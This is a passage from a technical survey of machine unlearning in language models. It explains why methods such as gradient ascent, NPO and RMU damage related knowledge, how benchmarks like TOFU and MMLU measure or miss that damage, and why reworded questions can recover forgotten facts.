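| Steps | Fall under GA | Fall under NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | Fall under NPO, $\beta=0.5$ |
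|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 | 18 |

With $\beta=0.1$, taking ten times as many steps lowers the log-probability by only about 23 more. But NPO never quite stops lowering it, and a fall of 29 already divides the probability by about four trillion, so NPO can also over-unlearn given enough steps.

Zhang and colleagues proved a result of this kind for logistic regression, a simple model that chooses between two answers. They measured how far the model's logits on the forget set move from their starting values. This distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes that the model has at least as many parameters as there are forget examples and that those examples hardly overlap, so it doesn't cover language models. Their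 TOFU runs showed the same pattern, though. When a model had to forget 20 authors, the distance between its outputs on the forget set and those of the original model grew very rapidly under GA, even with a retain term, but leveled off under NPO.

Wang and colleagues found that NPO tends to give large weights to examples whose unlearning does little harm to performance on the retain set, which protects utility but weakens the forgetting. This weighting is unreliable, though, because among examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the larger weights tended to go to those whose unlearning did more harm.

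### Weights that grow without limit

GA's loss has no minimum, and a model can follow it downwards indefinitely only if something inside the model also grows indefinitely. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, worked out what has to grow. They begin with the ordinary training loss on a target token, which GA tries to raise:

$$-\log p_y=\log\Big(1+\sum_{v\neq y}e^{z_v-z_y}\Big).$$

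Because the vocabulary is finite, this loss can become very large only if another token's logit far exceeds the target's. Doshi and Stickland measured a perplexity of 2.13 billion on Zephyr, which corresponds to an average loss of about 21.5. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a target token with that loss must have a logit at least 11 below the highest one.

The last layer computes the logits $z$ by multiplying its activations $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$, so $\|z\|\leq\|W\|\,\|a\|$. If the logits grow without limit while the activations stay bounded, the weights must also grow without limit. Garg and colleagues show that if the activations are unbounded, the gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. Under further assumptions, so do the gradients in earlier layers. Large changes to the last layer's weights can affect predictions on any subject, because every prediction uses those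 weights.

The theorems describe what happens to a plain feedforward network under pure gradient ascent if the loss keeps rising forever. Real runs stop much earlier and usually include a retain term. Garg and colleagues tested whether the growth still starts soon enough to matter, using GradDiff on the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5. They left the original weights fixed and trained only small added matrices called LoRA adapters. Within 1,000 steps the size of the gradients reached about 100,000, despite the retain term.

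They then passed the adapters' output matrix through the function tanh, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1. GradDiff had lowered the utility score from 0.52 to 0.28 with ordinary adapters, but lowered it only to 0.49 with the bounded ones. Since the loss and the data were the same, uncontrolled growth probably caused most of the damage in this setting.

Wang and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in Llama-2-7B. They used gradients to estimate how much each layer's updates affected performance. For GA, the estimate for the output layer remained large late in training, when the other layers had settled. They suspect that this layer was scaling up its outputs, which lowered the unbounded loss a little further. The largest effects overall were in the first third of the layers, which they think hold more general knowledge.

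### The penalty on ordinary words

Even a well-controlled loss can suppress words that don't carry the fact to be forgotten. Only the last two words of Carmen's answer, "Historical Fiction", reveal her genre, but GA and NPO also lower the probability of "writes in the genre of". Answers about other authors use the same phrases, so the retain term has to restore sentence patterns that the forget term is breaking down.

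NPO's weight makes this worse because it depends on the probability of the whole answer. If "of" has already become very unlikely but the rest of the sentence has not, NPO still pushes "of" down as hard as "Historical". Wang and colleagues tried a version that computes the weight separately for each token, so that the push on a token weakens as that token becomes less likely. When Llama-2-7B was made to forget ten authors, its utility was 0.63 with this version and 0.53 with standard NPO. They tuned $\beta$ separately for the two versions, so the change of weight may not explain the whole difference.

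Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, tested whether they could limit the damage by unlearning only the words that carried the unwanted information. In their TOFU experiment, NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to words that ChatGPT-4 had marked as carrying that information, utility still fell by 74%, to about 0.20. The model also became worse at predicting the ordinary words in the forget set, although the loss no longer targeted them. When they added ordinary training on those words, the model could still predict them and utility declined much more slowly.

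The direct penalty on ordinary words therefore caused only a small part of the damage in this experiment. Most of the damage to those words was indirect, through parameters they share with the unwanted words. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* shows that forget requests with many common words can degrade the model for ordinary users whose prompts contain those words.

### Why related knowledge suffers most

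The ordinary words in a forget-set answer are an extreme case of a wider pattern. Let $L_f$ be the forget loss and $\ell_q$ the model's loss on some other question $q$. One unlearning step changes $\ell_q$ by approximately

$$\Delta\ell_q\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell_q\cdot\nabla L_f.$$

If the two gradients involve entirely different parameters, the product is zero and the step does no harm. But if lowering the forget loss moves shared parameters in a direction that raises $\ell_q$, the answer to $q$ gets worse.

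In linear regression, the effect has an exact formula. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, consider a model that represents each example as a vector $x$ and predicts a number $x^\top\theta$. Someone asks for the removal of one example, $(x_f,y_f)$. If $\varepsilon$ is the current error on that example, the prediction minus $y_f$, each step of gradient ascent on the squared error changes the parameters by

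$$\Delta\theta=2\eta\,\varepsilon\,x_f.$$

Let $e_f$ be the model's error on the forget example before unlearning. Each step multiplies the error by $1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$, so it grows exponentially. (A softmax model differs here, because its push levels off at full strength.) The same step changes the error on a retained example $x_q$ by $2\eta\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ times the current error on $x_f$, where $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ is the inner product of the two vectors. After $T$ steps the error on $x_q$ has gone from $e_q$ to

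$$e_q+g\,\frac{\langle x_q,x_f\rangle}{\|x_f\|^2}\,e_f,\qquad\text{with } g=(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T-1.$$

Dolgova and Stich compare the resulting loss with that of a model retrained without the example. In a large dataset, removing one example hardly changes the retrained model. Nearly all the extra loss therefore comes from the ascent, and on average it is about

$$\sigma^2 g^2\,\frac{\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2}{\|x_f\|^4},$$

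where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data.

With vectors of length 1, a step size of 0.05 and 20 steps, the factor $g$ is $1.1^{20}-1$, or about 5.7. If a retained example's inner product with the forget example is 0.9, its squared error rises by about $26.6\sigma^2$. At an inner product of 0.3 the rise is about $3.0\sigma^2$, a ninth as much, and at zero the leading term disappears. For Carmen, questions about another invented writer of historical fiction might have high inner products, and questions about the boiling point of water might have low ones.

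Dolgova and Stich's experiments used image classifiers. In one, they removed half the pictures of couches from a collection with 100 classes. After gradient ascent, accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points below that of the retrained model on all retained training images, but 33.1 points below on the remaining couches. An average over the whole retain set would have hidden most of the loss on couches.

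Language models behave similarly. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning changed a model's answers more on retained examples that were closer to the forget set in the model's internal representations. In a question-answering experiment, *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) reports that the estimated difficulty of unlearning was about 50% higher when the forget and retain sets were similar in meaning. Chang and Khanna's stability analysis in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) gives a compatible result, that forgetting updates damage performance on retained data when the two sets are strongly aligned.

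These language-model comparisons vary the data, so some other property of the similar examples could explain the result. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia. They directed what each model learned from biology articles into a small reserved group of parameters for a share of the training steps, which ranged from none to all across the models. The larger the share, the more the model's representations of biology differed from those of other subjects.

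Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from all six models. With both RMU and a weighted form of GradDiff, the models with the most separate representations lost about a quarter as much performance on retained subjects as the least separated model, for the same amount of forgetting. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the difference was only about 1.3 times, and the error ranges overlapped. The models had just 254 million parameters, and the special training may have changed more than how separate the representations were. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that shared representations cause some of the damage.

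### A retain term protects only what its data covers

Adding a retain term protects the examples in the retain set from the harm unlearning causes, but an example with two parameters shows how it can fail to protect related knowledge just outside that set.

Suppose a model computes the logit $x^\top\theta$ for an example $x$. The retain set contains one example, $x_r=(1,0)$, which should get a logit of 3, and the forget set contains $x_f=(0.8,0.6)$. Retraining on $x_r$ alone, with the smallest parameters that fit, gives $\theta=(3,0)$. For a new question, $x_q=(0.6,0.8)$, this retrained reference model computes a logit of 1.8, or a probability of 0.86.

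Now suppose the developer unlearns $x_f$ by training it on random yes-or-no labels, which pushes its logit towards 0, and continues to train on $x_r$. The parameters $(3,-4)$ satisfy both objectives exactly. The logit of $x_r$ is still 3, so a test on the retain set would show no damage. But the logit for the new question falls to −1.4, which lowers its probability from 0.86 to 0.20.

The retain example has a zero in its second coordinate, so its loss doesn't depend on the second parameter. With GradDiff instead of random labels, gradient ascent could push that parameter further at every step, with no opposing gradient from the retain loss. Dolgova and Stich prove a general version of the random-label case for logistic regression. Training on the full retain set can restore agreement with the retrained model on every retained example, but not on new questions that overlap with the forget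 set. A language model has billions of parameters and developers often use small retain sets, so the parameters can change in many directions that the retain data doesn't constrain.

Choosing a better retain loss helps only to a limited extent. When Wang and colleagues combined NPO with different retain terms, the KL term protected the model better than ordinary training on the retain set, but both terms apply only to texts in that set.

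Wybitul and colleagues ran such a test when they unlearned biology, keeping medicine, chemistry and earth science out of both the forget and the retain data. Performance fell more on these subjects than on the retained ones, because they were close to biology and the retain data didn't cover them. A test that uses the retain training data cannot detect such losses. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found significant over-forgetting when it replaced a test on retain data with questions ranging from the target to distant topics. *PreUnlearn* notes that even a broad exam like MMLU can miss the damage.

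The problem doesn't depend on gradient ascent, because refusal training causes it too. Refusal training only teaches the model a new answer, and its updates shrink as the model learns that answer. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions, even though they weren't meant to forget the answers.

### Which of these causes apply to RMU?

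RMU doesn't diverge as GA does, because its forget loss is a squared distance from a fixed target and can't fall below zero. The loss's gradient with respect to the activations shrinks in proportion to their remaining distance from the target. The theorems on unbounded weights don't apply to RMU, because they concern a loss that can grow without bound.

A limited loss can still cause a large change if the target is far from where the activations started. Wang and colleagues found RMU very sensitive to the choice of layer and the steering coefficient $c$. On TOFU, with ten authors to forget, RMU reduced Llama-2-7B's utility from 0.63 to 0.58. The score for how much of the retain set the model still remembered fell from 0.83 to 0.13, much lower than with their weighted GA. However, they replaced RMU's own retain term with a KL term and applied RMU deep in the network, so other settings might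 do better.

RMU also penalizes ordinary words, but in a different form. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines RMU as moving the activations of every token in a forget-set text, so "the" and "of" are moved toward the same target as "Historical". *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that if all the activations reach that target, the later layers receive identical input and can no longer distinguish one forget-set text from another. If asked for the occupations of an author's two parents, the model would have to give the same answer for both, or no answer.

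Closeness to the forget set also matters for RMU. In the experiment with the six Wikipedia models, RMU did very little damage to retained subjects, but the damage was still about four times smaller in the models that kept biology most separate. This may help explain why RMU can look harmless on WMDP and damaging on TOFU. The retained authors in TOFU closely resemble the forgotten ones, whereas most subjects in MMLU have little to do with biosecurity or hacking.

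Like other retain terms, RMU's covers only ordinary retain texts, where it holds activations in place. It doesn't cover prompts that mention the forgotten subject and then ask about something harmless. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts in *RA²* by putting a WMDP question before each MMLU question and grading only the MMLU answer. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU alone and 29.4% with the extra question in front, not far above guessing.

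Some of that drop could come from distraction, since even an undamaged model may do worse when an irrelevant question comes before the real one. But a model unlearned with the method that Ling and colleagues propose scored 43.0% on the same test, and its 56.6% on MMLU alone was nearly identical to the RMU model's score. Distraction therefore probably accounts for no more than about half of RMU's loss. In another of their examples, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When the same question followed an introduction containing words such as "biosecurity", the model began a sentence and then produced a string of repeated letters.

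## How is the damage measured, and how large is it?

The RMU model that broke down on the chlorophyll question would pass most of the usual tests. Any test of utility covers a limited set of questions, usually with one answer format and one scoring method, so it can miss damage that shows up elsewhere.

The simplest test is accuracy on the retain set, but the result can be badly misleading if the method also trained on those questions. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used LLMU to unlearn harmful answers from Mistral-7B. Their retain set was TruthfulQA, 817 questions about common misconceptions, and the model's score on it rose from 0.56 to 0.61. On ARC-easy, which has simple science questions outside the retain set, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 69.2%.

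### TOFU's Model Utility

Maini and colleagues wanted a single number that would cover knowledge at several distances from the forget set. Their *Model Utility* applies three measures to questions about the retained invented authors, real authors and world facts:

- *Probability* is how likely the model finds the correct answer. On the retain set it is $p(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $|a|$ its length in tokens, so long answers don't score lower just for being long. On the other two sets it is the correct answer's share of the total probability of several options.
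- *ROUGE-L recall* is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's own answer.
- *Truth ratio* compares five wrong answers, $w_1$ to $w_5$, with a paraphrase $c$ of the correct one. If $P$ is the length-adjusted probability that the first measure uses on the retain set, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{P(w_1)+P(w_2)+\dots+P(w_5)}{5\,P(c)},$$

and the score that enters Model Utility is $\max(0,1-R)$. Suppose Carmen Montenegro were a retained author. If the paraphrase naming historical fiction had a probability per token of 0.6, and wrong answers such as "Romance" averaged 0.15, then $R$ would be 0.25 and the score 0.75.

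Model Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Maini and colleagues chose it so that one very low score would pull down the total. Here is an invented example:

| | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Truth ratio score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

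$$\frac{9}{\frac{1}{0.95}+\frac{1}{0.50}+\frac{1}{0.45}+\frac{1}{0.95}+\frac{1}{0.90}+\frac{1}{0.90}+\frac{1}{0.50}+\frac{1}{0.60}+\frac{1}{0.55}}=\frac{9}{14.03}\approx 0.641.$$

If unlearning cut ROUGE-L recall on the retained authors from 0.95 to 0.01, Model Utility would drop to 0.08, as intended. But if it cut recall to 0.50, Model Utility would still be 0.60, although the model had lost nearly half of what it could say about those authors. If the probability scores also rose a little, to 0.65 on real authors and 0.60 on world facts, Model Utility would be 0.644, slightly higher than before unlearning.

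*TULIP* (2026) cites a real case of such a rise, in which Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.627 before unlearning and 0.690 after. It attributes the rise to the probability scores, which unlearning can shift while the generated answers stay the same or get worse. It also argues that a true measure of retained knowledge could never rise, because unlearning only removes information. This is slightly overstated, since a retain term is ordinary training and may improve some answers. *TULIP* instead uses the average ROUGE-L recall on the three sets. This avoids the distortion but can detect damage later, because the probability of a correct answer can fall well before the model stops giving it.

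Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that training a model on the TOFU or MUSE material made it substantially worse at following instructions, even before any unlearning. So when Dorna and colleagues report that several tuned methods preserve nearly all of a model's utility on TOFU, they are comparing it with a model that this training may have already weakened.

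### Exams and written answers

A general exam such as MMLU covers far more material, but a large loss in a few subjects can have little effect on its average. If a model lost 30 percentage points on two of MMLU's 57 subjects and nothing on the others, its average over subjects would fall by only about one point.

*What Should LLMs Forget* tested unlearning on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge that includes questions about facts neighboring the forgotten ones. After unlearning with NPO, Llama-3-8B's score on the neighboring facts fell from 87.6 to 72.1, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.8%. Someone who looked only at MMLU would conclude that the unlearning had done almost no harm.

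Multiple-choice scoring can hide another kind of damage. The evaluator often compares only the logits for the letters A, B, C and D and counts the highest as the model's answer. The model can therefore score well even if all four letters have become very unlikely and it would write gibberish when answering freely.

Fan and colleagues looked for this effect after applying twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, with biosecurity texts as the forget set. Some of their tests required the model to write its answer, such as following detailed instructions and solving grade-school math problems. NPO and RMU did about equally well on multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse than RMU on the written ones. On one multiple-choice question, NPO had lowered the logits of all four answer letters far below those of the tokens the model would actually write, which formed a meaningless repeated string.

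The exams did detect some of NPO's damage. In another comparison in the same paper, the NPO model scored 46% on MMLU and the RMU model scored 60%. Exams can also make a method look worse than it is. DPO had no clear advantage over NPO on MMLU, but it stayed close to the original model on the written tasks.

### Fluency checks

Some evaluators test directly for broken text. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) adds a tenth score to Model Utility. This score is the average probability a classifier gives to the model's output *not* being gibberish. Because Model Utility is a harmonic mean, a fluency score near zero pulls the total close to zero, so the new score should catch collapse. However, the paper runs the classifier only on answers to forget-set questions. A method like RMU, which often produces nonsense on those questions, would lose utility points even if it did no harm elsewhere.

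*Learning What to Forget* (2026) measures how often the unlearned model repeats sequences of words. Since varied text can still be useless, it also has a language model grade the unlearned and original models' replies to the same prompts. A win rate far below 50% for the unlearned model is a sign of damage.

The second check matters because fluent writing is weak evidence that a model's knowledge is intact. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, one version of the paper's own method raised a fluency score, based on the variety of word sequences, from 706.6 to 717.7, but the same model scored 67.7 on neighboring facts, almost 20 points below the original. When Ko and colleagues asked their LLMU model how best to lose weight, it replied, "Ah, the smell of freedom is so sweet, like sugarcane in Cuba". LLMU trains models to give irrelevant answers, and this behavior seems to have spread to a harmless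 question.

### Knowledge holes

That reply comes from a search for questions that ordinary benchmarks don't ask. Ko and colleagues define a *knowledge hole* as a question that meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The information in the forget set is not enough to answer it.

The last condition separates collateral forgetting from the forgetting that the developer intended.

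They tested four methods: LLMU, gradient ascent with a KL term, NPO with a retain term, and RMU. For RMU, they used a Zephyr-7B model that the method's developers had released after unlearning biosecurity texts. They applied the other three to Mistral-7B, using a forget set of 50 harmful question-and-answer samples on topics such as drugs and weapons, and trained until the model stopped giving harmful replies. Both models date from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

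For some of the test questions, a language model picked four or five keywords from each sample in the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. If a dangerous instruction contained the word "mix", for example, the question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model then removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set, leaving 161 questions for the first three methods and 105 for RMU.

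Ko and colleagues found the other questions by *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The model that wrote the questions was Llama-2-7B. It took an existing question $s$ as a starting point and wrote a new one, $q$. The unlearned model gave an answer $r$, and an LLM judge assigned a score $J(q,r)$. The score was 0 for an invalid question, 10 for a valid question that drew gibberish, and something in between for other answers, with more points for worse ones. The full reward was

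$$R(s,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[J(q,r)+\lambda_{1}N_{\text{words}}(q)+\lambda_{2}N_{\text{meaning}}(q)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda_{3}H(\pi).$$

$\pi$ is the question writer's probability distribution over questions. The two $N$ terms reward questions that differ from the others in wording and in meaning. The KL term keeps the writer close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ so that it still writes sensible questions, and the entropy $H$ encourages it to try different ones. The constants set the weight of each term.

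Ko and colleagues kept the questions that had scored 10, filtered them as before, and removed near-duplicates. An LLM judge then graded the answers of the original and unlearned models from 1 to 10. A grade of 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

| Method | Keyword questions: average grade before and after | Share graded 1 after | Searched questions: average grade before and after | Share graded 1 after | MT-Bench before and after |
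|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3, 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.9, 1.1 | 89.4% | 6.7, 5.1 |
| GA with KL term | 7.3, 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1, 1.1 | 89.4% | 6.7, 5.5 |
| NPO with retain term | 7.3, 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.2, 1.2 | 82.3% | 6.7, 6.0 |
| RMU | 7.8, 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.7, 1.0 | 98.7% | 7.3, 7.0 |

The paper's summary gives the worst result in each group, failure on 75.2% of the keyword questions and 98.7% of the searched ones. The search kept questions because the unlearned model had failed on them, so the second figure mainly shows that the model fails again when asked the same question, not how often it fails in ordinary use. That figure also comes from a small sample, with failures on 74 of 75 questions.

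The 98.7% figure isn't good evidence of damage to distant subjects either, although the paper describes the searched questions as covering unrelated topics. The questions for RMU are mostly about virology, vaccines and diagnostics, which are close to the texts it unlearned. The questions for the other three methods do include everyday subjects such as food, history and entertainment. When asked how to catch a butterfly, the NPO model began a normal sentence and then repeated a digit and a letter. Such failures exist, but the search doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into one. Running the same search on a model fine-tuned on harmless text would help show how many of these failures any extra training creates.

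The keyword questions are better evidence, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without looking at the unlearned models' answers. About a third to three quarters of the answers to harmless questions near the forget set got the lowest grade. Standard benchmarks missed most of this damage for RMU, whose MMLU accuracy fell by only about one point. They showed more of it for LLMU, whose MT-Bench score fell by 1.6.

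The amount of damage also varies from run to run. The main LLMU experiment trained only small added matrices. Ko and colleagues repeated it with three random seeds, training all the parameters but more gently. The average grade on keyword questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. Their reported p-value of 0.016 matches a test that treats nine sets of answers as independent, although they came from only three unlearned models. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

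### Attempts to repair the holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by teaching it the lost answers to the questions they had already found. Ordinary training on the answers raised the average grade on keyword questions from 3.5 to 7.5, but harmful replies to forget-set prompts came back in 10% of cases. Training the model to match the original's output probabilities raised the grade to 7.2 and brought harmful replies back in 90% of cases. After both repairs, a new search still found questions the model answered poorly.

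They also tried adding the discovered questions to the retain set and unlearning the original model again, for three rounds. Harmful replies stayed at zero. Among 600 searched questions that were now in the retain set, the share with the lowest grades fell only from 90% to 62%. The share of keyword questions graded 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. Runs vary so much that these swings may be partly chance, but the repair clearly wasn't reliable. After each round, new searches again found questions the model nearly always failed.

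### Damage at different distances

*PreUnlearn* measures how damage changes with distance from the forgotten text, without selecting for failures. It sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. It then unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using GA, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate its own outputs with the target tokens made less likely. It measured damage as perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before. Under GA, Llama's perplexity rose on average 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4-fold on other topics. Damage followed the same order for every combination of model and method.

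Multiple-choice questions based on the passages showed a smaller effect. After GA, Llama's accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. Perplexity on distant passages more than doubled, but the model could still answer nearly all the questions about them that it could answer before. A rise in perplexity is therefore a poor measure of how many facts a model has lost.

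*What Should LLMs Forget* found the same effect of distance. But both papers compare the unlearned model with the original, not with a retrained model as Dolgova and Stich do. Retraining without the forget set may itself weaken nearby knowledge, so part of the loss the two papers measured near the forget set may not be collateral forgetting.

If damage depends on distance, a developer might be able to estimate it before unlearning anything. *PreUnlearn* tried to predict the ratio

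$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\text{ on the evaluation texts}}{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\text{ on the forget set}}.$$

A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means performance fell as much on the evaluation texts as on the forget set. Llama's average results under GA would give about 0.81 for texts on the same topic and 0.54 for texts on other topics. The predictor used 80 features of the texts, such as length, variety of words and similarity of meaning. The most useful feature was the distance between the centers of the two sets in a space that represents meaning.

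On a topic left out of its training, the best version of the predictor explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in $\rho$, depending on the model and the unlearning method. But the best version differed from case to case, and in one case where the best explained 75%, another explained only 26%. *PreUnlearn* also reports conflicting figures for how well the predictor ranks forget sets by risk. For UNDIAL, it gives a rank correlation of at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same test.

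Training the predictor required 90 unlearning runs, each on a different forget set, for every combination of model and method. Such an audit might be worthwhile for a developer who handles many unlearning requests, but hardly for a single request. The experiments don't cover RMU.

### Searching for unexpected changes in behavior

All these tests start from a guess about where the damage will be. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tried to find differences in a model's answers without such a guess. They gave the same prompts to a model before and after a change. One language model read about 20 pairs of answers and proposed a description of how the two versions differed. Another then used the description to guess which version had written each of a set of new answers. A description counted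 only if it improved the guesses by a statistically significant amount, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested. To check the procedure, they secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personalities, and the procedure identified the right one in every run.

They then compared Llama-2-7B with a 2023 version that other researchers had made forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 descriptions passed the test. On TruthfulQA, fewer than one of 15 passed on average. On prompts to continue a sentence, often about a particular person or thing, about 10 of 50 passed. The unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles.

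The effect was small. Given one answer from each version, a guesser using one of these descriptions would tell them apart about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Pope and colleagues looked at typical answers, so they could easily have missed rare failures like the knowledge holes that Ko and colleagues reported. Pope and colleagues' result suggests that unlearning one set of novels can leave most ordinary behavior almost unchanged while slightly damaging recall of facts about other names.

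### Repeated deletion requests

A developer who receives one deletion request will probably receive more. In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested repeated unlearning on models that handle images as well as text. Their benchmark has questions about 127 real entities, such as films, buildings and animals, divided into four batches. The models unlearned part of each batch in turn, and GPT-4o graded their answers about the entities they were meant to keep.

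The LLaVA models had answered all the questions correctly before unlearning, but LLaVA-7B's utility on the first batch fell to 0.24 out of 1 after one round of NPO and to 0 after the second. With GradDiff, it was 0.14 after one round and 0 after four. On TruthfulQA, the scores of models unlearned with the standard methods fell from about 0.5 to almost zero after three or four rounds. These runs show collapse, but they are weak evidence of how damage accumulates over rounds because the first round left so little utility to lose.

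With refusal training, Li and colleagues found that utility on the first batch fell from 0.51 after one round to 0.45, 0.37 and 0.27 as the model unlearned the other batches. The model increasingly refused questions that it should have answered. Damage also accumulated when they changed only its image-processing parts or only its language part. They think repeated updates disturb the connection between images and text. Text-only models have no such connection, so the size of their decline may be different.

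### How strong does unlearning have to be?

The damage depends heavily on when training stops. Ko and colleagues tested their LLMU model at three points:

| Training steps | Harmful replies on the forget set | Keyword questions graded 1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 0% | 6.5 |
| 600 | 4% | 0.6% | 6.3 |
| 740 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.1 |

Between steps 600 and 740, the model went from about two harmful replies in 50 to none, while the number of keyword questions with the lowest grade rose from 1 to 62 out of 161. Almost all the measured damage near the forget set appeared as the last few harmful replies disappeared. This was a single run, and the search could find isolated failures even at step 400.

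Unlearning that removes little can still damage related knowledge. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, GA lowered the forget-set score from 76.9 to 68.4, and the score on neighboring facts fell by almost as much, from 87.6 to 79.8. NPO lowered the forget-set score to 31.5 and the neighboring-facts score about twice as much as GA did. MMLU scores barely changed with either method.

Loss of knowledge close to the forget set is the best-established kind of damage. It appears with GA, NPO and RMU, in several model families, and sometimes when the model has forgotten only a little. Collapse is just as well documented, but mostly under strong unlearning; Doshi and Stickland, for example, measured a perplexity of 2.13 billion. For subjects far from the forget set, the evidence suggests that moderate unlearning lowers accuracy on exam questions by a few percentage points, and losses may be larger when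 the model has to write its own answers. Nobody has measured how often a carefully tuned unlearned model fails on the questions people ordinarily ask.

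## Why does a reworded question bring the answer back?

A model can lose general ability and still reveal what it was supposed to forget. The answer often comes back when the wording changes, and papers tend to treat two cases of this as one. In the first, the user rewords the question. A model that no longer answers when asked which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in might still answer when asked what kind of books she is known for. In the second, the user asks the exact question used during unlearning, and the model rewords the answer. It no longer gives the dataset's sentence about Carmen's genre but still answers that she mostly writes historical novels.

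When the answer changes, we have to explain where the probability went after unlearning took it from the original sentence, but a changed question requires explaining why the suppression didn't carry over to the new input.

### Reworded answers and the squeezing effect

Suppose a model can answer the question about Carmen in only three ways. It gives the dataset's sentence with probability 0.80, a paraphrase that also names historical fiction with probability 0.15, and an unrelated sentence with probability 0.05. Unlearning then lowers the probability of the dataset's sentence to 0.01, which leaves 0.99 for the other two. If they keep their old ratio of three to one, the paraphrase's probability rises to $0.99\times 0.75\approx 0.74$, so the model still reveals the fact about three times out of four.

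Gradient ascent favors the paraphrase even more, because it raises the logit of every other answer in proportion to that answer's current probability. If each answer has its own logit and the steps are small, the paraphrase ends up with almost everything:

| Answer | Before | After, with the old ratio kept | After, with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's sentence | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
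| Same fact, other words | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The unrelated sentence gains a little probability at first but ends up below where it started. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*. Lowering the probability of one output also lowers the probability of other unlikely outputs and concentrates it on the most likely one. The effect grows as the suppressed output becomes less likely, so it is strongest when training continues after the original sentence's probability is already close to zero. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers.

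This arithmetic works the same way whether or not an answer is true. If the sentence at 0.15 had named romance, the same steps would have made the model say "romance" nearly every time, and a developer might be happy with that. Squeezing causes leakage only if the model's most likely alternatives state the same fact.

The example also treats the three answers as independent, and in a real model they share parameters. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* uses a formula from earlier work for how one training step on the target sentence changes the log-probability of another answer $y_o$ to the same question $x$:

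$$\Delta\log\pi(y_o\mid x)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{G}.$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the loss exerts on the target's logits, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a change to the target carries over to $y_o$, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for probabilities having to add up to one. A paraphrase that shares the words "Historical Fiction" with the target probably has a large $\mathcal{K}$, so lowering the target's probability may lower the paraphrase's too. This effect works against squeezing, and only an experiment can show which is stronger.

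The same paper reports such an experiment, in which models were trained to forget 20 of TOFU's authors. The experimenters first sampled a range of answers to each question from the original model and sorted them into likely, less likely and unlikely groups. An LLM judge rated the likely answers closest in meaning to the dataset's answers. During unlearning, both GA and NPO at first made these likely answers *more* probable. Under GA the rise ended when the model broke down, but under NPO it lasted. The final NPO model's answers were almost as close to the dataset's answers as the likely group, and much closer than those of the retrained reference model.

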